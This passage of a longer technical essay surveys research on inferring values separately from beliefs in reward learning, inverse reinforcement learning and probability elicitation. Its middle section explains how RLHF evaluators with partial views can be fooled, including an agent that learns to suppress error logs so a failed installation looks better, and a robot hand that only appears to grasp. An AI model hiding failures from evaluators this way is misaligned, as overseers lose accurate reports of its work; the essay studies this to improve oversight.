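A program that learns from such comparisons needs a rule for how people make them. Researchers usually assume that a person scores each recording and tends to prefer the one with the higher score. Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the robot's state and action at time *t*, *r* is the reward function, and *s*_T is the state in which the recording ends. Marklund and Van Roy compare three scores.

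- The *partial return*, Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), adds up the rewards within the recording. It assumes that the person's beliefs have no influence on the choice.
- The *cumulative advantage*, Σ [*Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *V*\*(*s*ₜ)], adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. *V*\* is the total reward to expect from acting optimally, and *Q*\* is the total from taking the given action first and acting optimally afterwards. To recover the rewards from this score, the program has to assume that the person's beliefs are correct.
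- The *bootstrapped return*, Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *V*(*s*_T), adds up the rewards within the recording and then adds *V*, the person's own estimate of the reward still to come. This estimate can be wrong.

For example, a robot starts on square 2 in a row of six squares, and the treasure is on square 6. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the treasure adds 10. In recording L, the robot takes one step left, to square 1. In recording R, it takes two steps right, to square 4. Someone who thinks the row wraps around believes square 1 is one step from the treasure and values it at 9. Someone who knows the row doesn't wrap around sees that square 1 is five steps away and values it at 5. Both value square 4 at 8.

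| Score | L, if the person thinks the row wraps | R, same belief | L, if the person knows it does not | R, same belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

By partial return, everyone should prefer L because it is shorter, which is implausible for someone who wants the treasure and knows that the left edge is a dead end. Marklund and Van Roy also point to experiments by Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the partial return in 2017. The rewards their programs learned reflected both the rewards in the recordings and those that people anticipated. In chess, such a program might learn that capturing the queen is a goal in itself, when the person wants it only as a way to win.

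The other two scores predict the same choices here, but they lead a program to different conclusions. For someone who thinks the row wraps, moving left from square 1 is the best action, so its advantage is 0. A program that uses cumulative advantage searches for rewards that would also make this the best action in the real row, where the robot only bumps into a wall, so it must infer that the person likes bumping into the wall at least as much as walking to the treasure. A program that uses bootstrapped return fits *r* and *V* separately, so it can represent the person's mistake by giving square 1 a high *V* without changing the rewards.

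If two recordings end in the same state, they have the same *V*, which cancels, so a preference between them depends only on the rewards.

Complete records can separate Doctors B and C in the same way. Suppose each doctor compares two records of one ill and one healthy patient. Both patients received treatment in the first record, and neither did in the second. If a record's utility is the sum of its two patients' utilities, Doctor B, whose stake ratio is 2, prefers the first record, and Doctor C, whose ratio is 0.5, prefers the second. Neither doctor needs a probability of illness, because the records show who was ill. Marklund and Van Roy make a similar point about long recordings, in which the share of time spent in each state can take the place of a probability.

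### The alignment theorem

Their *alignment theorem* gives conditions under which the rewards learned from bootstrapped returns match the person's goals. These goals are preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over endless futures. Nobody can compare lotteries directly, so the theorem links these goals to preferences between recordings. It assumes two axioms.

- *Reward representation*: some reward function ranks lotteries as the person does, by the total reward to expect from them over the long run.
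- *Alignment*: the person imagines some way in which events continue after a recording, and prefers one recording to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues in that way. In this imagined future, the share of time spent in each state in the long run must not depend on where the future starts.

If both axioms hold, some pair of *r* and *V* reproduces all the person's preferences between recordings, and the *r* in any such pair ranks lotteries as the person does. This is true even if the future the person imagines is completely wrong.

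To see why, we can subtract the long-run average reward that the person imagines from every reward. After each recording, the remainders add up to a finite total, which serves as *V*. A false belief changes both *V* and the average, but the average is a constant, and subtracting it from every reward does not change how the person ranks futures.

The argument would fail if the average depended on the starting state, because the subtraction would then distort some rewards more than others. The alignment axiom therefore excludes people who think that one wrong move could trap the robot somewhere bad for ever. It also excludes people who ignore the future, although Marklund and Van Roy can include them by adding fictitious states to the problem. The model also assumes that the person sees the states on which the rewards depend, and that their picture of the world stays fixed, so watching the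 robot bump into the wall does not teach them that the grid has edges.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a simulated 5-by-5 grid. Two simulated people wanted a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, but one of them thought the grid wrapped around and so placed a high value on all the corners. Each compared pairs of random three-state recordings. To make the test hard, Marklund and Van Roy never let both recordings in a pair end on the same square. After about 15,000 comparisons, the program had recovered the reward function from either person's choices with a typical error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying *V* by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower, but making all the recordings end on the same square sped it up again.

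The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, as the program assumed, so the experiment does not show whether real people do. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when a program assumes the wrong score. The table shows whether the program is certain to learn a suitable reward function if it has unlimited data and knows how the environment really works.

| How the person chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
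|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row, but it fails when people with false beliefs choose by cumulative advantage. Suppose a recording shows the robot pushing left from square 1 ten times and staying where it is. Someone who thinks the row of squares wraps around and judges by bootstrapped return counts ten wasted steps and scores the recording −10 + 9 = −1. If they judge by cumulative advantage instead, they give each push the top score of 0 because they think it is the right move, whatever its result, so the total is 0. A program that assumes bootstrapped return would then infer a reward of 0 for pushing against the wall and −2 for each of the first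 two steps from there towards the treasure, so a robot that maximised these rewards would stay at the wall.

The method therefore depends on people judging recordings by what happened in them rather than by whether each action seemed right. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues suggest that people look ahead, but people would do that whichever way they judged.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

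People who evaluate AI systems often cannot see everything that happened. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training language models, people compare samples of a system's behaviour, a program learns a reward function from their choices, and developers train the system to maximise it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching on video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp.

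Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their evaluator sees an observation *o*, such as a log file, and gives each possible history *h* a probability. Write *G*(*h*) for the total reward, or return, of a history. The evaluator then values the observation at

Σ P(*h* | *o*) × *G*(*h*)

and tends to choose the observation with the higher value. A standard program assumes that the evaluator saw the whole history, so it learns how good a history looks.

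In one of their examples, a software agent has installed a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. It can also suppress error messages. The return is 11 if CUDA installs, 1 if the agent does not try, −4 if it fails openly and −5 if it hides the failure. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 for an open failure. The agent therefore learns to hide errors, although the evaluator prefers open failures to hidden ones.

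Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the system looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. A suspicious evaluator causes the opposite problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should not try, but the evaluator believes with probability 0.9 that silence hides a failure. The evaluator then values silence at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5 on average, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the agent gives up actual reward so that the evaluator underestimates the system less. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

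A program that knows the evaluator's beliefs can do better, but some of the return may stay ambiguous. Take any change *G*′ to the returns for which

Σ P(*h* | *o*) × *G*′(*h*) = 0 for every observation *o*

Adding *G*′ to the true returns changes none of the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines the true returns except for an overall constant and any change that both satisfies this equation and could come from some reward function. If zero is the only such change, the feedback determines which policy is best.

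Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the program can learn only the average of their rewards. It could raise one reward by 10, lower the other by 10 and still predict every choice. A system trained on the altered rewards might always turn off error messages.

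A second example doesn't have this ambiguity. The agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log shows nothing if NumPy installs successfully, so the evaluator can't tell success from not trying. But every state in the history where the agent doesn't try also occurs in histories the evaluator can identify, and the returns of those histories determine the return of not trying. The return of a silent success can then be calculated from the evaluator's average. This works only if a return is the sum of rewards for individual states.

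Lang and colleagues ran both examples with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the improved program knew exactly.

| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator makes of silence | Standard program | Program that knows the beliefs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | hidden failure, probability 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors | tries openly |
| CUDA, 10% | hidden failure, probability 0.9 | tries openly | does not try | does not try |
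| NumPy, 50% | success, probability 0.9 | does not try | uses normal log | uses normal log |
| NumPy, 50% | success, probability 0.1 | uses long log | uses normal log | uses normal log |

Knowing the beliefs led to the best choice in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the one failure to the remaining ambiguity, and the success in the other CUDA case to luck. They also construct a case in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than the standard method.

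Separating beliefs from values depends on having the right model of the evaluator's beliefs. If no ambiguity about the returns remains, a small enough error in that model causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large if the observations only just distinguish the possible returns, and the theorem gives no guarantee for larger errors in the model.

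### Modelling what evaluators notice

Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or simple, because real evaluators do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a complex system. A history's return is the sum of its features' strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator's rating uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths the evaluator believes are present.

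If the program knows these believed strengths, it can treat each rating as an equation and solve for the likes and dislikes. Suppose an evaluator with Doctor B's utilities rates records that state whether a patient received treatment but not whether the patient was ill. For patients whom the evaluator thinks have a 20% chance of illness, treatment gets a rating of 7.6 and no treatment 8.4. In terms of the benefit *B* and the harm *C*, this gives

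0.2 × *B* − 0.8 × *C* = −0.8

The true values, 4 and 2, fit this equation, but so do 8 and 3. Records of patients who the evaluator thinks have a 50% chance of illness add a second equation, 0.5 × *B* − 0.5 × *C* = 1, and only 4 and 2 fit both. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. A model is sure to be complete if the true features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the observations.

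The evaluator can therefore be wrong about individual cases, provided that the program has an accurate model of those mistakes. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. None of the ratings reflects a vulnerability, so they don't show whether the evaluator likes or dislikes vulnerabilities, and the program may end up rewarding them. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one. But a program that had only the first four blocks, and assumed that the evaluator had noticed everything, would infer that the evaluator did not mind vulnerabilities.

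A wrong belief model can also fit the ratings perfectly. If the program assigned the evaluator probabilities of illness of 0.5 and 0.8 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, solving the two equations would give a benefit of 2.2 and a harm of 3.8. This would wrongly imply that the evaluator minded needless treatment more than missed illness. A third rating could expose the error. Suppose another positive test raised the evaluator's actual probability to 0.8 and the probability in the program's model to about 0.94. The program would predict that the evaluator would rate treatment 1.85 points above no treatment, but the actual gap would be 2.8. This check works only if the evaluator gives numerical ratings on a constant scale.

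Since nobody can list an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré look for a broader model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. If the broader model is also complete, the program can use it to recover the correct returns without knowing the true model. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more.

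Their example is a robot hand that should press a button on a 2-by-2 grid, which the evaluator sees only from one side. Some mirror-image positions look the same from there. A program that allows any reward for pressing in each position cannot tell the rewards for these positions apart. The ambiguity disappears if the program assumes that the evaluator does not care whether the scene is mirrored.

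For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, which may be rich enough to express most human concepts as weighted sums. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and it depends on the broader model covering both what evaluators care about and what they believe they saw. If evaluators cared about something the model could not express, the program might attribute their ratings to other features that happened to occur alongside it.

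## What choices in changed situations can settle

If an observer assumes that an agent is rational, changing the agent's situation can reveal more about its values. When Doctor A treats one patient, the observer learns only that the product of odds and stake ratio is above 1. If the observer watches Doctor A decide about many patients and knows what risk of illness the doctor sees in each, the risk below which the doctor stops treating gives the stake ratio. This works only because the observer already knows the doctor's beliefs.

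### Ambiguity that more environments remove

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who can watch an agent in several environments. An environment consists of states, actions and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. The agent's reward function is the same in every environment.

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about an agent's reward function into two parts. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the experimenter has observed the agent in too few environments. *Representational* ambiguity, which includes the arbitrary zero and unit of the reward scale, remains however many environments the experimenter tries. The experimenter also can't refute a reward function that gives every state the same reward, because it makes all behaviour equally good, so Amin and Singh assume that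 the agent cares about something.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from square *y* and pass through *y* when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, it must value *y*, and the distances indicate how much.

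An experimenter who can set any transition probabilities can remove all the experimental ambiguity. They first pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of states that could be the best, and a similar search finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state lies between the two extremes. With 1,000 states, about 27 experiments would locate every reward to within 1% of the range, if each experiment shows what the agent does in every state.

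The same gambles would distinguish Doctors A and C, who rank the four outcomes identically. Both consider an untreated healthy patient the best outcome and an untreated ill patient the worst. Doctor A is indifferent between a treated ill patient and a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, while Doctor C is indifferent when the chance is 25%. For a treated healthy patient, the chances are 75% for Doctor A and 50% for Doctor C. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, treatment therefore has a benefit of 0.5 and a harm of 0.25 for Doctor A, and a benefit of 0.25 and a harm of 0.5 for Doctor C. Dividing benefit by harm gives the correct stake ratios, 2 for Doctor A and 0.5 for Doctor C.

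Real experimenters have less control over the environment. Amin and Singh also simulated a 10-by-10 maze in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. When the choice of environments is limited, they propose picking each new one to rule out as many reward functions as possible in the worst case. They prove that this method comes close to the best possible guarantee with only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

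*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result for agents that deliberately randomise, choosing better actions more often but not always. If we observe such agents in sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors, we can determine their reward function except for an added constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce ambiguity about the reward function, aiming to generalise to new tasks rather than only imitate past behaviour.

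Amin and Singh's method requires the agent to know how each environment works. For example, an agent offered a gamble with a 50% chance must believe that the chance is 50%. Suppose an observer watches doctors treat patients from registers with many different rates of illness. Doctor A stops treating when the rate falls below 1/3. A colleague with the same values might distrust the registers and always take the odds of illness to be four times what they imply. This colleague would stop treating at 1/9, the same threshold as Doctor D. Trying more registers, or drugs with different side effects, would not expose the error, because the colleague would still choose exactly as someone who trusted the registers and had a stake ratio of 8. If the observer also stops assuming that the agent is rational, adding environments may not rule out the reversed planners described earlier.

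### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, find that when an agent chooses between two options, its values are easier to infer if it is uncertain about the world. They study *inverse decision theory*, in which an observer infers from someone's decisions how that person weighs two kinds of error.

Their main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor's values affect the decision only through the treatment threshold introduced earlier, *t* = *C*/(*B* + *C*), which is 1/3 for Doctor A and 2/3 for Doctor C. If every patient's condition is obvious, both doctors treat everyone who is ill and nobody who is well, so their decisions never reveal this difference. A patient with a 50% risk does reveal it, because Doctor A treats the patient and Doctor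 C does not.

Quarantine decisions work the same way. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who had tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, whatever they thought about freedom and public health. People might well disagree about a traveller who had symptoms but no test result.

Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs. Suppose that at least a share *w* × ε of patients have a risk within ε above the doctor's threshold, and at least the same share have a risk within ε below it. The observer can then estimate *t* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after *m* decisions if

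*m* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(*w* × ε)

The observer can choose any estimate above every untreated patient's risk and no higher than any treated patient's risk. This estimate is accurate enough if at least one patient fell into each of the two bands around *t*. The probability that all *m* patients missed a particular band is at most (1 − *w*ε)^*m*, and so at most e^(−*w*ε*m*). Doubling this bound to cover both bands and requiring the result to be at most δ gives the formula.

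If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *w* is 1. An observer then needs 74 decisions for a 95% chance of finding Doctor A's threshold to within 0.05. That precision would place the stake ratio between about 1.6 and 2.5. If a tenth as many patients have risks near the threshold, the observer needs 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in every case. If no decision involves uncertainty, even an unlimited number of decisions is not enough.

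The doctor need not use all the available information, and in an emergency might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same formula applies to the risk implied by that information. If the observer doesn't know, the required number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the theorem needs a further technical condition. Assuming only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal on average is not enough to identify the threshold, even with unlimited data.

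All these results assume that both the doctor and the observer know how likely illness is given what the doctor sees. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice and suggest estimating the probabilities from data. But this gives the observer the true risks, which may differ from what the doctor believes. If the doctor underestimates the odds of illness, as Doctor B did earlier, the observer will infer the wrong values, and seeing more decisions will narrow the estimate around those wrong values.

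Laidlaw and Russell suggest checking whether a doctor applies different thresholds to patients with and without insurance, but this check has the same problem. A doctor with Doctor A's values who wrongly halved the odds of illness for uninsured patients would appear to have a threshold of 1/2 for them and 1/3 for everyone else. The uninsured patients would be treated unfairly whether the cause was a false belief or different values, but correcting the doctor's estimates would help only if it was a false belief.

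### Known values and unknown causal beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reverse the problem by considering an observer who knows what an AI system values and wants to predict what it will do in a new environment. The AI chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its *causal model*, which describes both what usually happens together and what would happen if someone changed part of the world. The observer can see the utility of each result, on a scale from 0 to 1.

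Bellot and his co-authors also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. This assumption might be reasonable for a system that learned by trial and error there. But grounding does not determine what the model predicts in other environments.

In their medical example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure is at either level 0 or level 1, and the utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Patients are of five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. The table gives the results under two causal models, with treatment 0 before the slash and treatment 1 after it.

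| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Results in training, both models | Results with second drug, model 1 | Results with second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The models make the same predictions for everything in training, where treatment 1 is better. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4 with the second drug, because those patients already had blood pressure at level 1. Nobody has seen the other three types at that level, so the training data don't show how they would respond. An AI with model 1 would keep giving treatment 1, while an AI with model 2 would switch to treatment 0.

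To find how far the models could differ, we subtract the expected utility of treatment 0 from that of treatment 1. Types 1 and 4 contribute 0.2 to this difference, because treatment 1 helps both and treatment 0 helps only type 4. The remaining 60% of patients could contribute anything from −0.6, if only treatment 0 helped them, to 0.6, if only treatment 1 did. So the AI could think that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4 or better by as much as 0.8. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, the lowest possible advantage is −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage over it were above zero.

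This uncertainty doesn't come from the AI's values. An AI with model 1 and another with model 2 would both want patients to do well, and they would make the same choices and predictions in training. If they chose differently after the change, an observer who assumed that they shared all their beliefs would wrongly conclude that their values differed.

### When the observer can rule out an action

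Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule out an action after someone fixes a variable at a value *z*. Write P*ₐ*(*z*) for how often that value occurs in training when the AI takes action *a*, and E*ₐ* for the average utility in those cases. If the AI has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out action *b* if and only if some other action *a* satisfies

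P*ₐ*(*z*) × E*ₐ* − [P*ᵦ*(*z*) × E*ᵦ* + 1 − P*ᵦ*(*z*)] > 0

The left-hand term assumes that action *a* always fails in the cases that training did not cover, and the bracket assumes that action *b* always succeeds in them. In the medical example, the formula gives 0.4 × 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = −0.4, which is negative and so does not rule out treatment 0. If 80% of patients had level 1 in training and the average results at that level were the same, the formula would give 0.8 × 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

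When the action does not affect how often *z* occurs, the condition can hold only if *z* occurred in more than half of the training cases. An observer therefore learns little from training about an AI's choices in situations that were rare there.

If the AI also sees some context *c*, such as the patient's age, the condition becomes

E*ₐ* × P*ₐ*(*c*, *z*)/[P*ₐ*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P*ₐ*(*z*)] − [E*ᵦ* × P*ᵦ*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P*ᵦ*(*z*)]/[P*ᵦ*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P*ᵦ*(*z*)] > 0

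where the averages now cover only training cases with both *c* and *z*. Whenever no action *a* satisfies the condition, some grounded model would make the AI prefer *b*.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. For each of the two treatments, the table gives a lower limit on how much better the AI could think it is than the other.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
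|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, blood pressure fixed at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximate grounding, with an error of up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of good results | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

The error in the second row is the largest difference, across all events, between an event's true probability and the probability the AI's model gives it. In the third row, the AI may value something other than the utility the observer sees, so both its values and its beliefs are uncertain. If the observer knew nothing about how the proxy related to that utility, both limits would be −1, and the AI's behaviour in training would not help predict its choice.

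Another relaxation allows the AI to be imperfectly rational, so that it reliably rejects an action only if another is better by more than some margin λ. The observer then has to replace the zero in the condition with λ.

The limits also become tighter if the observer knows that, among patients who are alike in some measured respect, those who naturally have level 1 show how the others would respond at that level. Knowing that the AI is grounded in several environments can help too, because the observer can combine the most informative data from each.

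An observer may remain uncertain about some of the AI's beliefs even if the AI never leaves the training environment. One example is how often the AI thinks treatment 1 harms a patient who would have done well with treatment 0. In both models this happens only to type 3, or 20% of patients. But other grounded models could put the figure anywhere from 0 to 40%, because nobody sees the same patient receive both treatments.

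### Recovering beliefs from competence

Two related papers seem to reach a more optimistic conclusion. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes the best decision after any of a large class of changes must have learned the true causal model of whatever affects its utility. An observer who knows the agent's utility can recover this model from the agent's choices. The result holds for almost all problems in which the agent's decision does not change the environment.

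The observer looks for the point at which a change in the situation makes the agent switch actions. Suppose the observer knows that Doctor A's stake ratio is 2, which gives a treatment threshold of 1/3, and wants to find the probability the doctor assigns to illness. The observer tells the doctor that the patient may have taken a pill that cures the illness, and raises the stated chance of this until the doctor stops treating. The doctor stops when the chance reaches 1/3. At that point the probability of illness has fallen to 2/3 of its original value and equals the threshold, so it started at 0.5.

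In this simple case, a second switching point lets us find Doctor A's probability and threshold without knowing the stake ratio. We know from the pill case that the threshold is 2*p*/3, where *p* is Doctor A's original probability of illness. Now suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the patient has been cured, some chance that the patient has just caught the illness, and otherwise nothing has changed. Doctor A starts treating when the chance of a new infection reaches 1/6. That leaves a 1/3 chance that nothing has changed, so the probability of illness is 1/6 + *p*/3. This must equal the threshold of 2*p*/3, so *p* is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3.

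The pill also separates Doctors A and D, because Doctor D would keep treating until the chance of a cure reached 4/9. Rescaling could not separate them earlier because each doctor still judged the chance of illness for themselves. The pill changes that chance by an amount both accept. If a doctor doubted the stated chance, or thought the pill had side effects, the calculation would give the wrong answer.

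Richens and Everitt apply the same idea to many variables by mixing changes in different proportions. They also prove that if the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, although the observer may miss weak causal links. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without further training, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

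This is consistent with the medical AI's unpredictability because the two observers have different evidence. Bellot and colleagues assume only that the AI's beliefs are correct in training, so both model 1 and model 2 are possible. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent also succeeds after the change. If model 1 is true, an AI with model 2 would choose treatment 0 for patients taking the second drug and do badly, so it would not meet their assumption. An observer who knows that an AI will succeed in the new environment therefore already has the information missing from the training data.

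In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals and keep the environment the same. They point out that planning uses a goal and a world model to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. Their method uses a policy and known goals to find the world model.

Their observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed and sees which one it pursues. For example, the agent might succeed if at least *r* of its next *n* attempts at something work, or if fewer than *r* do, but have to commit to one of these at the start. The value of *r* at which it switches indicates how likely each attempt is to work. If the agent can follow goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *f* times the best possible, the error in a recovered probability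 *P* is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *f*))]

For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.1 when *n*, the number of steps the agent can manage, is 51. An agent with half the best possible chance of success would need to manage 101 steps for the same accuracy. The observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing a policy that is optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are.

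They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to follow longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise or see only part of their environment. It also describes a policy for two goals that is optimal whenever one probability is at least as large as another, so an agent could master both goals without knowing either probability exactly.

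The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. Richens and colleagues note that an observer could instead assume that the agent does well according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers what the agent believes, whether or not it is true. This requires less than Savage's theory does, because the observer needs to see only which action the agent takes for each goal, not how it ranks the other actions. But the observer must still know that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given.

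An observer learns less from an agent's success with many goals in one environment than from its success in many environments. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can reach every goal in an environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. The medical AI could likewise learn to reach any goal that depends on treatment, blood pressure and results in its training hospital. Models 1 and 2 make the same predictions about all three, so the observer still could not tell which treatment the AI would choose for patients taking the second drug.

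## Asking for beliefs, and studies that split human disagreements

An observer can also ask people what they believe. If Doctor A says that illness has a probability of 0.5 and Doctor D says 0.2, dividing each doctor's product by the reported odds gives stake ratios of 2 and 8, which distinguishes the two doctors. But people may answer carelessly or have reasons not to be fully truthful, so economists often pay for accuracy. The payment makes the answer a bet, so the answer can again depend partly on the person's values as well as their beliefs.

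### Paying for an honest probability

A *scoring rule* sets a person's payment according to the probability they report and what then happens. The most popular is the quadratic scoring rule, which starts from a flat sum and subtracts a penalty based on the square of the error. Suppose a researcher asks a doctor for the probability *r* that a patient is ill, and later pays, in dollars,

100 − 100(1 − *r*)² if the patient is ill

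100 − 100*r*² if the patient is well

If the doctor's actual probability is *p*, the expected payment is

100 − 100[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = 100 − 100*p*(1 − *p*) − 100(*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* = *p* and negative otherwise. Doctor A, whose probability is 0.5, expects $75 from reporting 0.5 and only $66 from reporting 0.8. Economists call a scoring rule *proper* if the honest report is the only best one. However, a small lie, such as reporting 0.55, would cost Doctor A an expected loss of only 25 cents.

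This calculation assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to the doctor if the patient is ill as if the patient is well. Write *v*(ill) and *v*(well) for what an extra dollar is worth in each case. Raising the report slightly increases the payment for an ill patient in proportion to 1 − *r* and reduces the payment for a healthy one in proportion to *r*. The two effects balance when

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *v*(ill)/*v*(well)

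The reported odds are therefore a belief multiplied by a value, just like the product that determines whether the doctor treats.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of an investor who wants to rely on a financial analyst's forecast but cannot see which shares the analyst already owns. Suppose a scoring rule determines the analyst's pay for the forecast. The analyst thinks a share is as likely to rise as to fall, and will have $200,000 if it rises and $100,000 if it falls. If doubling the analyst's wealth halves what an extra dollar is worth to them, their best report gives odds of 1 × 1/2 on a rise, which is a probability of 1/3. The analyst gains by understating the chance of a rise because the scoring rule then pays more if the share falls, when an extra dollar is worth more to them. An investor who took the report as the analyst's actual belief would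 think the analyst expected a fall.

Payment for a report can distort it when the state of the world changes how much the money is worth to the person reporting. Hoping for one outcome is not enough. A doctor who badly wants the patient to be well, but would value an extra dollar equally whether the patient is well or sick, still does best by telling the truth, because the hope adds the same amount to the doctor's utility whatever the report.

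The usual references for this problem are Kadane and Winkler (1988), *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, and Karni and Safra (1995), *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities*, which Tsakas cites for the point that one report cannot identify a belief without an assumption about utility. A better scoring rule does not remove the need for that assumption. Some researchers pay people with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of with money, which makes attitudes to risk irrelevant, but the prize may still be worth more in one state than in another. Any scoring rule offers a menu of bets, one for each possible report, and in these bets, as in any others, thinking a state more likely has the same effect on choice as valuing the payoff more in that state.

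### Checking whether a report is exaggerated

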